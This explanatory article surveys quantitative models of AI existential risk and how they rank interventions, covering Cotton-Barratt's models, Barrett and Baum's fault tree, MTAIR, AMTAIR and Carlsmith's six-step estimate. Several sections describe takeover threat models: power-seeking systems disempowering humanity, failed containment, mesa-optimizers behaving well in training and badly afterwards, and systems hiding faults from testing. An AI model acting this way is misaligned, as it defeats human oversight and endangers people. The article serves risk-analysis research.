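# Quantitative models of AI risk and how they were used to compare interventions

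## What a quantitative model of AI risk calculates

A quantitative model of AI risk is a set of equations that uses beliefs about the future of artificial intelligence to calculate the probability of a disaster and estimate how much an action would lower it. The disaster is usually an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The technology is usually transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers have been building such models since about 2015, largely for funders and policymakers. A foundation, for example, might pay for technical safety research or a campaign to slow development. Both are interventions, or actions a funder, government or company can take to change the outcome. The foundation would want to know the marginal effect of each, which is how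 much the outcome changes with one more unit of money or work.

Insurers estimate this sort of risk from past losses, but here there are none. *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (Kumar, 2016) quotes the head of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, as saying, "Computers have never taken over the world and killed everyone before." The modeller therefore has to build the estimate from parts for which there is some evidence, or at least some informed opinion.

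### The common recipe

The modeller starts by dividing the future into possible worlds, which usually differ in three features. Timelines are a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from a stated partial level of capability to a stated full one. Alignment difficulty is how much work it takes before advanced AI reliably does what its developers intend. A model with three possible dates, two speeds and three levels of difficulty has eighteen worlds.

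The modeller gives each world a probability, so that the eighteen add up to one, and writes down the risk of catastrophe in each world as things stand. Then comes a second set of risks, on the supposition that somebody has carried out the intervention. The benefit is the average difference:

benefit = sum over all worlds of (probability of the world) × (risk without the intervention − risk with it)

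Dividing by the cost gives the points of risk removed per dollar, and the intervention with the highest figure tops the ranking.

Choosing the probabilities is hard because the features are correlated. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, report an argument that AI created earlier would take off more slowly, because it would run on slower hardware, and would therefore be easier to contain. An early date also leaves less time to design the AI safely. A modeller who sets the probability of a slow takeoff without considering the date ignores both effects. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that the number of pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. They write that most current risk models assume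 independence, seldom with any justification.

Models that calculate timelines and takeoff speed, rather than taking them as given, need a measure of progress. The usual measure is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a laboratory finds a training method that reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, its existing machines supply twice as much effective compute as before. A modeller can assume that a capability needs a certain amount of effective compute and calculate when hardware spending and software progress will together supply it.

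### Two interventions, with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. AI arrives either soon or late, with equal probability. Intervention A is a set of quick safety fixes for the systems that companies already run. Intervention B is a training programme for new safety researchers, who will be ready in time only if AI arrives late.

| | AI soon | AI late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
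| Probability | 50% | 50% | |
| Risk with no intervention | 35% | 22.5% | 28.75% |
| Risk with A | 31% | 21.5% | 26.25% |
| Risk with B | 35% | 16.5% | 25.75% |

A removes 4 points of risk if AI comes soon and 1 if it comes late, an average of 2.5. B removes 0 and 6, an average of 3.0. If each costs $10 million, A buys a quarter of a point per million dollars and B buys three tenths, so B wins. (B could cost up to $12 million before A caught up.)

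The probabilities, risks and costs are parameters, which a user can change without changing the model's equations. Sensitivity analysis means changing them, one at a time or together, to see how much the result changes. If p is the probability of "soon", A's benefit is 4p + (1 − p) and B's is 6(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 5/9, or about 56%. A funder who puts the chance of "soon" at 60% should therefore choose A, but lowering that subjective estimate to 55% would make B the better choice.

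That funder may not want to name a single value for p. A Monte Carlo simulation instead runs the model many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from probability distributions. If every value of p between 30% and 70% is equally likely, A beats B in about 36% of the runs, but B still leads by half a point on average.

Now suppose that some of the people B trains go on to make AI more capable, so that B also shifts 5 points of probability from "late" to "soon". With B, the chance of "soon" is then 55%, and the overall risk is 0.55 × 35% + 0.45 × 16.5%, or about 26.7%. B's benefit falls from 3.0 points to about 2.1, which is less than A's 2.5, even though none of the original inputs has changed.

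The formula above allows an intervention to change the risk inside a world, but not how likely each world is. This is a structural assumption, a choice about which variables exist and how they connect, so no parameter setting can undo it. Varying the inputs would never reveal that B has a side effect. Once the modeller adds the link, its strength becomes a parameter, and a shift of only 2.7 points is enough to bring A level with B. The break-even value of p also drops, from 56% to about 45%.

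Jackson and colleagues observe that modellers choose a model's structure before they estimate any parameter and find it hard to revisit those choices afterwards. They recommend keeping several models with different structures and comparing the results. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the interventions in the same order, which Jackson and colleagues consider a good sign. Matching rankings are a weaker sign when the models leave out the same factor, since any number of models that omit intervention B's side effect could rank B first.

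Another objection, made by Lohn (2026) in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, is to assigning probabilities at all. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible sides have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability of rolling one. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6, and four could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, and Lohn argues that ignorance far outweighs randomness in AI risk. An expert who says 25% may have solid evidence on both sides or almost none, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

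In the example, if the Belief in "soon" were 30% and its Plausibility 80%, the evidence would not show whether the probability is above or below 56%, so it would not determine the ranking. The funder would still have to spend the money on something or keep it. For that decision, the threshold is probably more useful than the ranking, because anyone can compare it with what they know about timelines.

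### The Global Priorities Project's proposal

In the first half of 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, called for research proposals on reducing AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that recommended $1,186,000 towards the work, describes the call as the first wave of a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded. Two of the funded projects aimed to build models of the kind described above.

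The Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group that studied how to choose between causes, proposed a model of "the marginal cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety" in an abstract on the Future of Life Institute site. Its scenarios would differ in when human-level AI arrives, what architecture produces it and whether something better quickly replaces it. The researchers planned to take timelines from existing work, study how well people had prepared for earlier challenges, and ask experts for the rest. A decision-maker could then have compared direct work on safety with theory and building research capacity. According to the abstract, direct work is preferable if AI is close, and the other two are preferable if it is distant. The recommended grant was $119,670, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*.

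Owen Cotton-Barratt, the researcher named on that grant, published a working comparison of this sort in 2015. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, set work aimed at AI within 20 years ("soon") against work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The value of a little extra work is the probability of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows how hard a problem is to within several orders of magnitude, he reasoned, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. One more unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will have done by the deadline. An early deadline means a small x, so each unit counts for more. This gives

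value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total later work ÷ total soon work)

The relevance term allows for what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people have a better idea of what will help if AI is close. The median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much, even though "soon" was much less likely.

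That calculation assumes that work done today has no influence on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the reverse, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Somebody who raises the total so far by 1% has then raised it by 1% at every later date as well, and under logarithmic returns the deadline drops out of the sum. What matters is how much work already exists on each problem. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes later work about half again as valuable as soon work. The estimate of timelines is the same in both models and the order is reversed. (The second formula also leaves out relevance. Putting the 1.5 back in gives 0.99, almost a dead heat.)

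Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He therefore concluded only that neither kind of work beats the other by orders of magnitude, and that there is a weak case for more attention to early arrival. The parameters were also uncertain. Five people's guesses at the ratio of total later work to total soon work ranged from 1.4 to 30. With a ratio of 1.4 instead of 10, the first model favours later work too. He also warned that both models' results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

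Kumar reports that by the summer of 2016, Cotton-Barratt thought the model needed another division, between worlds in which a single actor uses AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and worlds in which nobody does. His colleague Max Dalton had meanwhile built a model of how money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. It suited technical research better than research on strategy or ethics, whose effects are harder to quantify. A funder using such a model would have to take care not to rank strategy work lower for that reason alone.

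### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

The recommended funding for the second project, from Baum's institute, was $100,000, and according to its summary, it would "calculate how much the actions will help". Barrett and Baum used fault trees, a method from the safety analysis of nuclear plants. A fault tree has the accident at the top and, below it, the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. In their model, the accident is a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

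Six conditions must all hold. Superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, and humans must build a "seed" AI that can start the process. Containment must fail, and so must human attempts to give the AI safe goals. The AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on its unsafe ones. The conditions about building the seed AI, containment and human attempts at safe goals branch into more detailed causes.

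Barrett and Baum laid an influence diagram over the tree, with arrows running from decisions to the events they affect. They included five interventions: review boards for risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. The diagram shows where each one acts. Review boards affect whether anybody builds a seed AI and whether the builders try to contain it, while encouragement of safety research acts at thirty separate points, all on the branch about safe goals. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research, so a funder could not use the diagram alone to judge how strongly each intervention acts or to choose among the five.

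Barrett and Baum were unusually open about their doubts over the tree's structure, labelling two gates "AND/OR?" because they did not know which type was right. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designers could build in four safety measures before launch, and that each fails half the time, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough for safety, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, and the chance of that is about 6%. If safety needs all four, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, and the chance is about 94%. Barrett and Baum suggested including this doubt in the model by giving each version of the gate its own probability. That works only for doubts the modeller has noticed, and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project later mapped far more hypotheses, partly to reveal more of these doubts.

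A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, assigned probabilities to the six conditions and multiplied them, as Joseph Carlsmith later did with six steps of his own. They set three of the probabilities to 1 for convenience and estimated the others from a published dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Estimates based on Bostrom's arguments implied a 51% chance of catastrophe, those based on Goertzel's implied 10%, and a mixture of the two, weighted by Baum and his colleagues' own judgement, implied about 25%. They said that they had made the estimates with little effort, for illustration, and that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

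Baum and colleagues' treatment of confinement is more useful than their percentages. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes containment less likely to fail. But it may also deprive the AI of the contact with people from which it could learn what they value, which would make attempts to give it safe goals more likely to fail. Because the model multiplies these two probabilities, a measure that cuts the first by a fifth and raises the second by a quarter leaves the risk unchanged. Bostrom had favoured strict isolation and Goertzel had argued for openness, and Baum and colleagues suggest that each was emphasising a different factor. Settling the disagreement would require an estimate of how both probabilities change with the strength of confinement, which they left to future research. Without that estimate, the model cannot be used to determine whether strong confinement is better than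 doing nothing.

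## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

Mapping what researchers disagree about can reveal structural doubts that a modeller would otherwise miss. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) drew a diagram of important and controversial hypotheses about making AI do what people intend, and of how these relate to problems and proposed solutions, to help researchers find where they disagreed. They left out premises that safety researchers mostly accept, such as the claim that an AI could combine great intelligence with almost any goal. The diagram contained no probabilities, and they warned that it did not include every argument for or against an idea.

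The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, set out to extend this map and turn it into a quantitative model. It began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which paid for one year of work. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the laboratory led the project. Cottier and others from outside the laboratory joined as volunteers. After the first year, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, supported most of the outside members. The Future of Humanity Institute paid for Eth's time, and Englander continued under a separate Johns Hopkins grant.

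*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced a series of posts presenting the team's draft. The team planned to draw a qualitative map of the hypotheses, then add data and expert estimates, which users could replace with their own. A Monte Carlo simulation would then give the probability that transformative AI arrives by a certain date, that a particular catastrophe happens, or that a particular safety approach prevents it. Someone considering investing in one approach could see how the payoff changes if computer hardware improves faster than expected. In 2021 this quantitative part was still mostly a plan, and nearly all the posts were about the map.

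### How to read the diagram

The team drew the map in Analytica, a commercial program for building decision models. The map is an influence diagram, in which arrows connect shapes that represent uncertain claims or quantities. An oval or rounded box with a thin outline is a single variable, while a box with a thick outline is a module that opens to show its own diagram. Small squares represent AND, OR or NOT, like the gates in a fault tree.

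An arrow in MTAIR's diagram has a weaker meaning than one in Barrett and Baum's. It means that information about the first variable changes the estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, one module contains arguments by analogy with human evolution. If evolution produced human intelligence easily, engineers may find it easy too, so the module has arrows to the parts of the map about timelines and takeoff, even though the difficulty of evolving intelligence has no causal effect on AI development.

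This distinction matters for comparing interventions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it is easy and 40% if it is hard. The overall risk is then 25%. Suppose also that the chance of companies reporting many successful safety tests is 80% if alignment is easy and 20% if it is hard. Someone who learns of many successes should raise their probability that alignment is easy to 80% and lower their estimate of the risk to 16%. But if a foundation pays companies to publicise more successes, alignment does not become easier and the risk is still 25%. If the diagram has an arrow from "successes" to "alignment is easy", a user could set "successes" to "many", recalculate, and wrongly credit the foundation with reducing the risk by 9 percentage points. Anyone who wanted to compare interventions with MTAIR's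 diagram would first have to identify which arrows are causal.

The diagram is also acyclic, meaning that the arrows from a variable never lead back to it. This rules out simple feedback loops. For example, AI might speed up economic growth, which would pay for better hardware, which would speed up AI further. To include such a loop, the modeller has to split each variable by date, so that AI in 2030 influences hardware in 2031 and so on, and make new estimates for each added date.

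### From hardware progress to loss of control

The map concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly meaning machines that can do almost all the intellectual work people do. The team thought HLMI would precede transformative AI and probably cause it. The modules on the left of the diagram cover what leads to HLMI: progress in hardware, progress in AI methods and how much more HLMI requires, neuroscience, the race between developers, and analogies and general beliefs about intelligence.

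These feed a module on the paths to HLMI. The path matters as well as the date, because safety research may suit only one type of system. For example, work on making a brain-like AI safe is most useful if HLMI comes from copying the brain's methods. This part of the model was supposed to estimate timelines once the model was complete.

The next module covers takeoff, including whether capabilities grow gradually or jump and whether AI systems improve themselves. Researchers dispute whether HLMI will be an agent that pursues goals or a collection of systems that each perform a service. An agent would be more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. Researchers also dispute whether it could succeed, and the answer partly determines the probability of a very fast takeoff, which in turn affects the probability of catastrophe. Two experts who give very different probabilities of catastrophe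 may therefore differ mainly on a question early in the map, whether HLMI will have goals.

Another module covers learned optimization, also called mesa-optimization. Training might produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and this goal could differ from the one the developers trained it on. The system could then perform well in training and behave badly afterwards.

The earlier parts of the model feed into the question of whether HLMI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The team modelled two ways of preventing harm. Developers might align the system before they switch it on, or they might correct it while it is running, for instance by making it corrigible, so that it accepts changes and shutdown.

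If both fail, the map shows two types of disaster. In "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", a single system or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to dominate the rest of the world, and causes an existential catastrophe. "Loss of Control" covers slower failures, including some in which nobody gains such an advantage. Cotton-Barratt had concluded in 2016 that his own model needed a similar division. Barrett and Baum's tree starts from one self-improving "seed" AI and has no obvious place for the slower failures, so a funder using it could easily assign no value to an intervention aimed at them. MTAIR's map has a place for such an intervention, but the funder would still need numbers to judge it.

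### What it would take to value one research agenda

The map also has modules for programmes of safety research. The team's main example was iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, because its supporters had published more than most about how it would work and what it assumed. In IDA, a person works with several copies of an AI assistant to answer questions that the person could not answer alone. Next, developers train a new assistant to give the same answers by itself. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. Supporters hope the assistants will become more capable while staying aligned with the person's goals.

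The part of the map about IDA ends in a variable called "IDA research successful". The team took success to mean a clear, vetted procedure for aligning an actual HLMI. They noted that IDA seems to address outer alignment, finding a training objective that a system could fully pursue while still doing what its overseer wants, but does not necessarily achieve inner alignment, getting the trained system to adopt that objective reliably. Even if IDA succeeded, developers could still end up with a misaligned machine because of learned optimization.

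The team gave no numbers for this part of the map. To work out what $10 million for IDA would buy, a modeller would need at least these, for which the values are invented:

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance that IDA research succeeds without the money | 10% |
| Chance that it succeeds with the money | 12% |
| If it succeeds, chance that it is ready in time and developers use it | 50% |
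| Chance that somebody also solves inner alignment | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe if any of these is missing | 30% |
| Risk of catastrophe if all of them are in place | 10% |

The money adds 2 points to the chance of success, so the benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 points, or 0.08 of a point of risk. If the chance of solving inner alignment is only 10%, the benefit falls to 0.02 of a point, although nothing about IDA has changed. Likewise, solving inner alignment is worth more if IDA or something like it has succeeded. A funder who assesses each agenda separately will therefore get a different answer depending on how much money the other already has.

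Some of these values also depend on the rest of the map. Early HLMI leaves less time to finish the research, and developers in a close race may refuse to use a procedure that slows them down. The 30% must account for the chance that developers correct a misaligned system after launch. Otherwise the model will overstate IDA's benefit by counting disasters that developers would have averted without it.

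### Why the team began with card sorting

The MTAIR team did not think that AI safety researchers agreed yet on which variables matter. If they did, filling in the map would be straightforward in principle. The modeller would show experts the diagram, ask whether the structure was right, collect a probability distribution for each variable, average the experts' answers and run the simulation.

The team considered asking experts "will mesa-optimizers emerge?", but one obstacle was that researchers used the term in different ways. If one expert defined it broadly and answered 90%, while another defined it narrowly and answered 10%, the average would be 50%, an estimate neither expert holds. Experts who are not already worried about learned optimization may also not understand the question well enough to answer, so the replies would come mostly from people who are worried. A question about when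 HLMI will arrive has a similar problem if some respondents think the concept makes no sense.

Researchers also disagreed about the model's structure. Some expect AI to be aligned by default, and others think that almost no possible AI is aligned. They may disagree about which variables belong in the model, in which case they can't express their disagreement just by giving the same variables different values. The team wanted to find out which disputes were about structure and which were only about numbers.

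Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble therefore worked on methods that did not require experts to give probabilities. They adapted one of these, pile sorting, from sociology and anthropology. A participant receives cards with terms from AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful. The participant can add a card for a missing term or copy one that belongs in two groups, and explains the reasons while sorting. The interviewer asks what the terms mean, how they are related and whether other people would agree. Comparing the piles from several experts should show where their understanding of the field differs.

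When the team described this method, they had tried it only on themselves. They had found no way to summarise the results except by discussing them at length, so it was unclear how to turn piles of cards into probabilities the software could use.

The team was also unsure whom to ask. AI safety researchers know the vocabulary, but some of the questions belong to machine learning, cognitive science or evolutionary biology, and the most knowledgeable researchers have the least time. People who are good at inventing useful concepts may also be worse at prediction than generalist forecasters, so the team considered asking specialists about the model's structure and both specialists and forecasters for the numbers.

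Even a complete set of answers would have left out some uncertainties, so the team planned to add "meta-uncertainties", such as the possibility that long-term forecasts are unreliable or that the diagram itself is wrong, and use them to reduce confidence in all the results. They had not decided how to represent an expert's confidence in an estimate. One option was Dempster-Shafer theory, which uses the measures of Belief and Plausibility that Lohn later applied to AI risk.

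The team asked whether the conceptual map might prove more useful than the estimates. The map probably was more useful for finding the source of a disagreement, which had been Cottier and Shah's purpose and doesn't require numbers. A funder choosing between two grants could use the map to work out which questions to ask about each, but not to determine which grant was better.

### How much the team quantified

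In a forum comment, Englander wrote that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative part or the formal collection of expert views. A year after the first posts, the team's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), described an "initial software-based implementation that can incorporate probability estimates". Its abstract gives no probability of catastrophe and no ranking of interventions. In 2023, members of the project ran a calculation in Analytica, but based it on Joseph Carlsmith's much smaller six-step argument. The full map seems never to have had a complete set of expert estimates, and there is no sign that anyone used it to rank interventions.

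Valentin Meyer, who tried to automate the project's work, writes in a later chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, that the MTAIR team gathered estimates through structured interviews with experts and tested which parameters most affected the conclusions. This description is closer to what the team planned than to what they reported doing. Meyer also estimates that each argument took 200 to 400 expert hours to formalise, based on team reports and the complexity of the models.

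Part of the difficulty is the number of probabilities required. A true-or-false variable with three true-or-false inputs needs eight, one for each combination of inputs, and each additional input doubles the number. Gates and formulas reduce this number, but only by assuming how the inputs combine.

### AMTAIR: extracting models from text

By 2025, language models could do some of the reading and drafting. Meyer's master's thesis in philosophy and economics, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR, a system that turns a written argument into a Bayesian network. The network is an acyclic diagram like MTAIR's, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

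Meyer's chapter *AMTAIR* describes the system's two stages. In the first, a language model lists the variables in the text and works out which ones influence which, then writes them as an indented outline with each event's causes below it. A person can check the outline before the second stage, in which the software generates a question for every probability the network needs and the language model answers from the text. The model uses stated probabilities such as "70%" and has to choose a number for words such as "likely". Where the text gives no guidance, a separate procedure picks the least committal values.

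Meyer first tested the system on a textbook example in which rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass and people seldom run the sprinkler in the rain. The system found the three variables and the links between them, but two of the probabilities in its output seem to be swapped. The output lists a 45% chance that the sprinkler is on and a 32% chance that the grass is wet, but the conditional probabilities beside them imply roughly 32% for the sprinkler and 45% for the grass.

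A more serious mismatch appears in the network for Carlsmith's argument, which has 23 variables and 29 arrows and required more than 100 probabilities. In the extract that Meyer prints, the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI is 20.8%. A catastrophe is 95% likely if that happens and impossible if it doesn't. The chance of catastrophe should be 0.208 × 0.95, or about 20%, but the extract shows 5%, which is Carlsmith's published figure. A policy that halves the risk would lower it by 10 percentage points from a 20% baseline but only 2.5 from a 5% baseline, so the error could change how the policy compares with any intervention outside the model.

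Meyer tested how well people could do the same job by asking Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, both experienced in formal logic, to build networks by hand. One of the texts was a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen on how existing and near-term AI could add to existential risk. Johannes and Jelena worked separately and agreed almost completely on the main variables and links, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, for example on the chance of nuclear conflict if AI has compromised political decisions. Meyer thought a reasonable reader could assign a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 to the paper's statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare".

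This supports the decision to separate structure from probabilities, and it suggests that some written arguments do not contain enough information to determine the probabilities. It is weaker evidence about the software, because agreement between two people does not show that the software's output matches theirs. Meyer says that the software matched them on the main causal chain and that its probabilities fell within the range of their readings, but he gives no accuracy score. His summary of results describes what a full validation "would likely reveal", and he did not measure the 70–80% structural accuracy he mentions as a level at which the software could be useful. The gain in speed is clearer, since each person needed four to six hours for the Bucknall paper and the software took less than two minutes.

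Meyer also shows how one could use a network to judge a policy. In his version of Carlsmith's argument, there is a 70% chance that companies deploy misaligned systems. He supposes that a government requires safety certification before deployment, that the requirement works 80–90% of the time, and that the 70% chance falls to 10–20%. The risk of catastrophe then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%.

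Most of that result comes from the assumption. If the risk is proportional to the chance of deployment, cutting the chance from 70% to between 10% and 20% leaves a risk of between 0.7% and 1.4%, which can be calculated without the network's 23 variables. The estimate of how well certification works came from outside Carlsmith's argument and was based on a loose comparison with regulation in other fields. The calculation also assumes that certification acts at only one point. If the rule drove developers to countries without one, or gave companies false confidence in the systems that passed, the benefit would shrink, as it did for the invented training programme once that had a side effect. Meyer suggests testing a policy in networks taken from several authors, which might expose such an omission if one of them had discussed it. He gives no costs and compares certification with no other policy,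 so this example does not produce a ranking either.

In *Discussion*, the thesis's chapter on objections, Meyer warns against using the system without human review or on politically contentious texts. The software has trouble with unstated assumptions and with sentences that have several conditions, and different runs can produce different networks from the same text. Meyer had not yet done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. In *Conclusion*, he calls the validation preliminary and the links with real governance "more theoretical than practical".

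AMTAIR is also limited to what people have written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project that interviewed AI safety experts, cites MTAIR as an attempt to learn experts' views from the literature and objects that many of those views exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. The interviewer found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. A network extracted from the best-known papers could miss that opposition, and finding it would still require talking to experts, the step at which MTAIR had slowed.

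## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and the effect of adding uncertainty

MTAIR's full map needed more probabilities than the team could collect. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) made a shorter argument that needed only six. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which then asked other researchers to review it. He considered one kind of disaster, in which AI systems that people can no longer control take power from humanity permanently by 2070. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and he did not ask which interventions would help.

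### Six conditions and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, or APS systems. An APS system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands the world well enough to work out what it could gain from power over people. The danger comes from APS systems whose objectives lead them to seek such power when nobody intended them to.

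Carlsmith gave each of his six claims a probability on the assumption that all the claims before it are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
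| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. (Meyer's network gives the 20.8% as the chance of a permanent loss of power, which comes two steps later.)

These numbers are Carlsmith's judgements. He put the incentives at 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks, though companies might get the same work from collections of specialised systems. He put the alignment claim at only 40%, partly because he expected testing to expose many faults before launch, unless a system managed to hide them. He considered the trillion-dollar claim more likely because, by that stage, some developers would be tempted to deploy a dangerous system and not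 all of them would be careful. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and humanity would still have a chance to recover control after that much damage, so he put the takeover claim at 40%.

Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high probabilities for the six claims, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound because it leaves out some cases, such as the possibility that somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

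In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The revised report still has the original six probabilities, so a reader can't tell what changed. Doubling the probability of the alignment claim to 80% would bring the total above 10%, as would raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15%, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. A funder might respond to the first change by paying for alignment research, but the second gives no reason to favour any one step.

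### The reviewers and the 2023 model

The reviewers gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's claims, and in 2023 the MTAIR team put these into an Analytica model. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the reviewers' median risk as 9.15% and reports that their estimates varied dramatically. It has no results for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's division into steps. The spread therefore reflects disagreement about the probabilities but not about the structure of the argument, which the team had earlier identified as a major source of dispute.

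For each claim, the team fitted a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers. They converted each probability p to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit, and used a bell curve with the same spread as the answers. The team calls uncertainty about what probability to assign "meta-uncertainty". For the claim that APS systems will be feasible, the distribution is almost flat, so an expert could hold nearly any view. For the claim that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, most of the distribution is close to 100%.

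A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from each distribution and multiplies the six. Half of the products are below 1%, and about a tenth are above 15%. The team interprets this as a 50% probability that an expert would put the risk below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the actual reviewers' median of 9.15%. At least part of the gap exists because the simulation draws the six values independently. A simulated expert can combine one reviewer's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about takeover, and a single very low value makes the product small.

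The team also included "outside views", which judge a prediction by the record of similar predictions rather than by its own steps. The five they discussed include an analogy with the arrival of a more intelligent species, which suggests danger, and the records of past predictions about human extinction and about transformative technology, which suggest doubt. The other two are the accuracy of long-range forecasting in general and the likelihood that this century is the most important in history. The user has to turn these considerations into a probability and decide how much weight to give it. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended weighting the outside views equally with Carlsmith's steps.

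Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six steps give a risk of 9% and the outside views give 2%. A simple weighted average is about 7.3% if the six-step estimate gets three times the weight of the outside views, and 5.5% if the two get equal weight. An intervention that halves the 9% lowers the average by about 3.4 percentage points in the first case and 2.3 in the second. The benefit of any other intervention on Carlsmith's steps shrinks in the same proportion. The weights could therefore change whether AI safety is a better use of money than some other cause, but not how those interventions rank against each other.

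### A survey that gave 1.6%

The MTAIR team was partly replying to Bates, who used a similar chain of steps in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* to argue that the risk was much lower than most people in the field believed. Bates, who has a background in health economics, wrote the essay under the pseudonym Froolow for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI is developed, and had given 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its strategy.

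Bates surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three sites where people often discuss AI risk. Of the 42 who replied, 14 considered themselves experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, with two changes to match the contest. Bates asked respondents to assume that AI had arrived, and added a question to separate AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause extinction. Bates also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because the method could not handle complete certainty.

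The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplies the answers to get a "synthetic" estimate. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the estimates were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Low results are common because a single low answer keeps the product low even when the other answers are high. If four steps have a probability of 60%, one has 10% and the last has 100%, the product is 1.3%.

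Bates used the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, as the headline figure instead of the arithmetic mean of the synthetic estimates, 9.65%. Calculating the geometric mean of odds involves converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root, where n is the number of estimates, and converting the result back to a probability. A few values close to zero can greatly lower this average. Only the geometric mean of odds was low enough to meet the fund's 3% example.

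When a reader asked about outliers, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. The headline figure therefore depended heavily on a few extreme answers from a small group of volunteers. Bates considered the full distribution more important than any average and expected its general shape to hold if the data changed. Without the outliers, low risks were still more common than high ones, but very low risks were much rarer.

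### Why the median falls and the mean does not

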